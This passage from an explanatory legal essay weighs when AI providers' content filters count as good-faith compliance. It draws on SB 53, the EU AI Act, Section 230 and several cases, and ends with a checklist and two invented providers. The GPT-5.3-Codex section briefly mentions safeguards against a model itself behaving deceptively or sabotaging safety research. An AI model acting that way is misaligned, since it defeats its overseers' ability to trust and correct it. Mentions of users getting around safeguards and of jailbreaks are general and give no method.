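SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to verified tiers but don't specify how much protection those tiers need. In June, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed federal rules that would partly fill this gap. Developers would have to publish a system card when they released a model for general access under "materially weaker safeguards" than those of an earlier model of similar or greater ability. This requirement would cover a company that quietly loosened its public filter for a new model, but not a release for verified users only, because that isn't general access.

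Other parts of the proposal would cover verified tiers. Developers would have to report on the risks of all the models they serve externally at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of each report. Outside organizations with access to versions with reduced or removed safeguards would need security that matched the sensitivity of that access, if it could be misused. Anthropic already imposes security rules on its verified customers by contract, and the proposal would give those rules legal force and extend them to its competitors' customers.

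Penalties would rise with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations, so they could cost a large company far more than California's $1 million. In extreme cases, a government agency might also be able to restrict access to a deployed model. Anthropic suggests limits on that power, such as letting the agency act only on listed violations and allowing a quick appeal to a court. The company has an interest in those limits after what happened to Fable 5, but they would also protect its competitors and the customers who depend on their models.

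## Judging whether a filter is good-faith compliance

A company can point to its filter whenever something goes wrong. Whether the filter should count in the company's favour depends partly on the legal meaning of good faith, which differs among the few laws that use the term.

### Good faith in existing law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has no general defence for companies that tried their best to comply. Its good-faith exception applies only to the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the statements must also have been "reasonable under the circumstances". A company may therefore still have broken the law if an executive sincerely announced that a filter covers all traffic without asking the engineers. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators added this exception by amendment, in a round of changes that also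 lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million.

The duty to follow one's own framework has no exception for good faith. If a company promised to run a filter on its API and someone accidentally left it off, the company failed to comply. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, so a court might treat an honest mistake more leniently, but the law doesn't mention good faith there.

SB 53 also uses the term "good faith" in its protections for staff. Employees who manage the risk of serious incidents can anonymously report a danger or violation that they believe in good faith exists. A large developer must investigate, send the employee monthly updates and normally show the reports to its officers and directors every quarter. An engineer's report of a gap in a filter would therefore make it hard for management to claim later that nobody knew about it.

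The European Commission announced that for a year from August 2, 2025, it would not reproach signatories of the Code of Practice for violating the AI Act if they had not yet carried out all their commitments. It would "consider them to act in good faith" and help them finish. The Commission's *General FAQ* is more cautious, stating that the AI Office will "not necessarily" treat such companies as having broken their commitments. Both versions excuse companies that need more time, but not a signatory that never intends to build adequate safeguards.

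That year is over, and the AI Office can now demand access to a model, require further mitigation or impose fines if talks are not enough, although it still prefers to start with technical discussions, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Article 101 of the act allows fines for negligent as well as intentional breaches, so a provider that sincerely tried to comply can still be fined if it was negligent.

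A clause in Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 (*Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code) protects online services from liability for voluntarily restricting, in good faith, material they consider obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". The clause covers companies that block too much, but not those that block too little.

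The statute doesn't define good faith, so courts have had to. *Section 230* (Brannon and Holmes, 2024), a US Congressional Research Service report, describes how trial courts have done this. One court held that the provider must actually believe the material is objectionable for the reason it gives. In another case, a search-optimization company claimed that Google removed its websites from search results because the company was cutting into Google's revenue, and the court found enough evidence to let the claim proceed. Ignoring a user's repeated requests for an explanation can also suggest bad faith. A mistake alone may not be enough to show bad faith, and one court thought the same of selective enforcement.

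In the case most like a dispute over a language-model filter, the Republican National Committee sued Google because Gmail was sending the committee's emails to spam folders. It offered a study as evidence that Gmail did this far more often to Republican campaigns than to Democratic ones. The court ruled in 2023 that the study alone did not show bad faith, and it gave more weight to what Google did after learning of the errors than to the error rate. The study did not attribute a motive to Google, Google had worked with the committee to reduce the problem, and the committee's own test suggested that technical features of the emails were responsible.

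Other internet laws of the 1990s combined good faith with a standard of performance. The Communications Decency Act made it a crime to show indecent material to minors online, but offered a defence to anyone who had taken "in good faith, reasonable, effective, and appropriate actions" to keep them out, as quoted in an ACLU brief to the Supreme Court. In *Shea on Behalf of American Reporter v. Reno* (1996), the federal court for the Southern District of New York found that publishers could not be certain that even their best efforts would be effective. The Supreme Court struck down the provisions the following year. According to FindLaw's summary of the decision, the Court called one version of the defence illusory for a similar reason, since the necessary screening software did not exist and nobody could know whether recipients would use it.

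Congress tried again in 1998 with a law that gave a defence to anyone who restricted minors' access in good faith by requiring a credit card, or by other "reasonable measures that are feasible under available technology". Courts blocked that law too, and it never took effect, but its wording is a more realistic standard for a filter.

### Sincerity, competence and result

These laws mix three things that are easier to judge separately. *Sincerity* is whether the provider intends to reduce the risk. *Competence* is whether a capable provider, knowing what this one knew, could reasonably have chosen the same measure and run it the same way. The *result* is whether the measure prevented the harm.

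| Rule | Sincerity | Competence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 230's blocking clause | Required | Mistakes may be excused | Not required |
| SB 53's exception for statements | Required | The statement must be reasonable | Not required |
| 1998 defence | Required | Measures must be reasonable and feasible | Not required |
| 1996 defence | Required | Measures must be reasonable and appropriate | Measures must be effective |
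| SB 53's duty to follow the framework | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | The company must do what it promised |

Good-faith compliance is a sincere and competent attempt to achieve what an obligation is for, whether or not it succeeds. A sincere team can build a bad filter, and a company that installs one only for show may never be attacked, so neither sincerity nor a clean record is enough. Results still matter as evidence. An outsider can infer little about a provider from one successful jailbreak, but ten successful uses of the same jailbreak over six months suggest that nobody tried to stop it.

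### Why a permissive filter can comply

Suppose a provider lets borderline hacking requests through, and a criminal uses one of the answers to break into a company. The provider's lawyers would probably argue that no filter catches everything, that a stricter filter would have hindered defenders, and that the law requires only reasonable measures.

No filter catches everything, but that excuses a provider only for the misses it couldn't avoid. If it could have affordably retrained its classifier to miss 5% of attacks instead of 20%, without blocking more harmless requests, it can't blame the limits of the technology for the additional 15% of attacks it missed.

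Over-blocking also does harm, especially to security teams during an attack and to patients with medical questions. China's standard limits how often a model may refuse legitimate questions. But this harm can justify a looser filter only on the subject where it occurs. A provider can't justify a loose biological-weapons filter by pointing to complaints from penetration testers. The provider should also have considered other ways to help legitimate users, such as a fallback model or verified access, before loosening the filter for everyone.

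Whether a claim of reasonable measures holds depends on which law applies. In its findings, California's legislature hoped for "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but SB 53's enforceable duty is to follow the published framework. A permissive filter therefore complies if the framework allows it, but not if the developer promised a stricter one there. A developer can't meet the EU's duty to mitigate by promising little. Complying with SB 53 also doesn't rule out a negligence claim, because its duties add to those under other laws.

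A permissive filter can be good-faith compliance if the provider chose it for reasons it could defend at the time. Reasons its lawyers put together after an accident are much less convincing.

### Why having a filter may not be enough

Critics reply that the provider may have known about the gap, that it may have left the filter loose to make money, and that a filter is easy to install and cite as evidence of compliance.

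Knowing about a gap makes it harder to excuse, but knowledge alone shouldn't prove bad faith, because any provider that tests its filter properly will find gaps, and the safest legal strategy would then be not to test. A fairer judgement depends on how much harm the gap allows, how long a fix should take and what the provider does in the meantime. Suppose, hypothetically, that 50 harmful requests a week pass through a gap. A provider that fixes it in two weeks lets through 100, while one that waits six months lets through about 1,300. If the harm is severe, even two weeks may be too long, and the provider should close the route until the fix is ready.

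A commercial motive is fairly weak evidence of bad faith, because nearly every decision a company makes has one, including the decision to be strict. It is more useful to ask, as courts do, whether the stated reason is a pretext. If a company writes that it raised a threshold to help defenders, but its internal messages show that the sales team asked for the change and nobody measured its effect on defenders, the stated reason is probably a pretext.

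The question of good faith also applies to filters that block too much. In a 2019 case that Brannon and Holmes describe, a security company's software labelled a rival's programs as potentially unwanted. A federal appeals court held that the company could not claim Section 230 immunity if it blocked the programs because they benefited a competitor. The company denied this motive. Anthropic's critics made a similar accusation about its restriction on frontier AI development. However, no court has decided whether this part of Section 230 applies to a model that declines to write chip code.

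A filter's low use of computing power is poor evidence that the provider added it in bad faith, just to have something to point to. Anthropic's 2026 design used a small fraction of its predecessor's computing power and was apparently no easier to break. It is more suspicious if the provider runs the filter where few attackers go, or collects its flags and does nothing with them.

### Raine v. OpenAI

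In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his death by suicide at 16. They allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages to ChatGPT for self-harm, 23 with more than 90% confidence, and that the company neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around its safeguards.

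If the parents' account is right, the classifier worked, and the failure was in how OpenAI responded to its flags. This would be worse for OpenAI than if the classifier had missed the messages, because the company couldn't blame the limits of its technology. A single flag is often false, but hundreds on one account are hard to explain as errors.

Blocking every flagged message was not necessarily the right response, because a person in distress may be worse off if the conversation suddenly ends. OpenAI could also have shown crisis resources, changed how the model answered, sent the account to a human reviewer or, for a minor, contacted a parent. If a court accepts OpenAI's account, the referrals it describes would be a response of some kind, but the court would still have to decide whether they were adequate as the warnings accumulated.

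Section 230 probably gives OpenAI little protection. Its good-faith clause protects blocking, but the complaint is about a failure to intervene. Its other main protection covers information from "another information content provider", and ChatGPT's answers are at least arguably OpenAI's own.

No ruling reported by June 2026 makes a finding on these allegations. That month, The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) published the order that grouped Raine with 11 other cases in San Francisco Superior Court. The order concerns how the cases will proceed. The motion behind it lists four suits, not including Raine, that accuse OpenAI of breaking a criminal law against encouraging suicide. The blog warns that the motion is a partisan account.

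More suits have followed. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), the Habib family alleges that on March 30, 2026, their son asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life, and that OpenAI had the technical ability to flag dangerous conversations but alerted neither his parents nor the authorities before he died 23 days later. The timing of the alleged conversation matters for good faith because the Raines had described a similar failure seven months earlier, so OpenAI could not say that the problem was new to it. OpenAI had introduced parental controls in the meantime, and a court would have to examine whether they applied to this account and worked.

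*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general announced their own lawsuits against OpenAI on October 14. The states filed separately but coordinated their complaints and share the same lawyers, so their similar accusations are not eight independent pieces of evidence.

### Grok's paid image generation

In early January 2026, people on the social network X were using Grok, xAI's model, to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualized images. On January 9, X began allowing only paying subscribers to generate images through Grok's replies. Reporters found that free users could still edit pictures in other ways, including through the separate Grok app.

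Charging for access reduces the number of people who can use the feature, and payment details make offenders easier to trace. The 1998 law accepted requiring a credit card as a good-faith measure because most children don't have one, and the risk was that children would see adult material. But a fake sexual image harms the person it depicts whether or not its maker has a subscription. Unlike verified access, a subscription gives no evidence of the user's purpose, and there is no legitimate use for sexual images of real people who haven't consented.

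The British prime minister's office objected that X had turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened an investigation on January 12. Two days later, X announced that it was blocking all users, including subscribers, from using Grok to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. California's attorney general opened an investigation the same day, and the European Commission began formal proceedings on January 26.

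All three investigations were still open at the end of January, and an open investigation does not establish that anyone broke the law. X announced a block on the content itself only five days after the paywall, which suggests that it could have done more than add a paywall. The announcement is not evidence that the block worked.

### The Midas Project and GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, California's AI safety law, within weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI disputes the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The watchdog says the framework therefore required special safeguards against the model itself behaving deceptively or sabotaging safety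 research, and that OpenAI released the model without them.

A dispute over a promised filter would depend on the same duty, although these safeguards do not filter users' requests. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the framework requires the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk comes with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI included this interpretation in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), published with the model on February 5.

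OpenAI says its tests and internal experts found no such autonomy, but acknowledges that it has no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Midas Project points out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

If the wording of OpenAI's safety framework is unclear, it seems fair to interpret it against OpenAI, which wrote it. Courts often treat unclear contracts this way, although a safety framework isn't a contract. OpenAI could also have clarified the framework before the release, since SB 53 lets companies amend theirs.

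If OpenAI honestly and reasonably misread its framework, the exception for statements could protect its claim that it had complied, but would not excuse a failure to install safeguards that the framework required. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets companies choose their own plan.

When Nolan reported the dispute on February 10, California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, so the Midas Project can't take its claim to court under this part of the law. Its accusation remains unproven, and OpenAI disputes it.

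### Six questions to ask about a filter

The following questions are an original synthesis. They are not a legal test, and no court or regulator has adopted them. They are meant to help someone judge a filter without guessing what its makers were thinking.

1. Does the scope match the risk? The filter should cover the harm that the obligation is about. X's paywall did badly here, because it restricted who could make the images and not which images Grok would make.

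2. Did the provider justify the threshold in writing? The document should give both error rates, explain which harmless requests the provider wanted to allow and predate any incident. A reader can also check it against the cost rule. If scores are accurate probabilities, blocking only above 5% treats one miss as being as bad as 19 false alarms. A provider that does this while describing the harm as catastrophic has some explaining to do.

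3. Does the filter cover every access tier, and if not, did the provider give reasons for the exceptions? Vetting and monitoring can justify a looser filter for a laboratory. It is a much weaker reason that the provider never got around to filtering the API.

4. Did anyone test it under attack? The testers should have had enough skill, time and incentive to succeed, and they should have tested the version that customers actually use. A small provider can't hire a team for thousands of hours, but it can try published jailbreaks and pay an outsider for a few days.

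5. Does the provider fix known failures? It should have a list of them, with the date it learned of each, the person responsible and what it did. This includes failures to respond to flags. An empty list is a bad sign, since it usually means that nobody looked.

6. Are its public claims accurate? "Our filter blocks most requests for weapons instructions in our app" is a claim that someone can check. "Our AI is safe" is not.

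A provider shouldn't add up its answers and declare itself compliant because four out of six are good. A perfect test record doesn't make up for a filter that is missing from the most dangerous tier. False claims are also serious in themselves, because other people rely on them when deciding what precautions to take.

### Two invented providers

Alder and Birch both sell access to language models and are large enough for SB 53 to apply. Alder has a permissive cybersecurity filter, which it describes in its published framework. Birch has a strict filter against weapons instructions, but only in its own app.

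In Alder's tests, the filter misses 12% of harmful hacking requests and wrongly flags 0.3% of harmless ones. A stricter setting would miss 6% and flag 4%. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, the stricter setting would stop six more harmful requests out of every million requests and block about 37,000 more harmless ones. Alder's choice is better unless a miss is worse than about 6,200 false alarms. Alder wrote that it thinks a miss is less harmful than that because its model can find flaws but rarely exploits them, and because free open-weight models do equally well on the tasks Alder allows.

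Birch's filter catches 95% of the harmful requests it checks, but it runs only on the app, which carries 30% of traffic. If misuse is spread evenly across traffic, the filter stops 28.5% of it, and an attacker can avoid the filter altogether by opening an API account. Birch's website says, "Our model is safeguarded against weapons misuse," without limiting the claim to the app.

| Question | Alder | Birch |
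|---|---|---|
| Does the scope match the risk? | Yes, for the model's current abilities | The subject is right, but most traffic is unfiltered |
| Is the threshold justified in writing? | Yes, with both error rates and a comparison with open models | Yes, but only for the app |
| Are all tiers covered or the exceptions reasoned? | Yes, with looser settings for vetted security teams | No, and nobody recorded a reason for leaving out the API |
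| Was it tested under attack? | An outside team spent 400 hours on the app and the API | Experts attacked the app only |
| Are known failures fixed? | Alder fixed two jailbreaks within nine days and has a dated plan for a third | An engineer reported the API gap seven months ago, and it is still open |
| Are public claims accurate? | Alder states that its filter misses some attacks | No |

Alder has a better claim to good faith than Birch, even though its classifier's detection rate is 88% and Birch's is 95%. This would remain true if a criminal used one of the answers Alder's classifier let through, because Alder knew that this could happen, had a defensible reason to accept the risk and told the public. A court might still rule against Alder if it applied the 1996 standard of "effective" measures or found Alder's comparison with open models careless.

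Birch's legal position depends on its framework. If Birch promised in it to use the filter on all its models, it violated SB 53 by leaving the API unfiltered, whatever its intentions. If the framework mentions only the app, Birch may have followed it, but the sentence on its website is probably misleading. After the engineer's report, Birch would have difficulty claiming the exception for good-faith statements. The person who wrote the sentence may have been sincere if they had never seen the report, but a company that publishes such a claim without asking its engineers has not acted reasonably.

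The sentence can also cause harm that a bad classifier alone wouldn't. The homework app's developer might read it, conclude that the API includes a weapons filter, and decide not to add one.

Birch could correct its website in an afternoon, which would make the site honest but leave the API as dangerous as before. That might be enough in California if Birch's framework promises nothing more, but in the EU Birch would still have to mitigate the risk. If Alder's next model can write working exploits that open models can't, Alder's written reasons for its filter threshold will no longer apply, and keeping the old threshold would be negligent.
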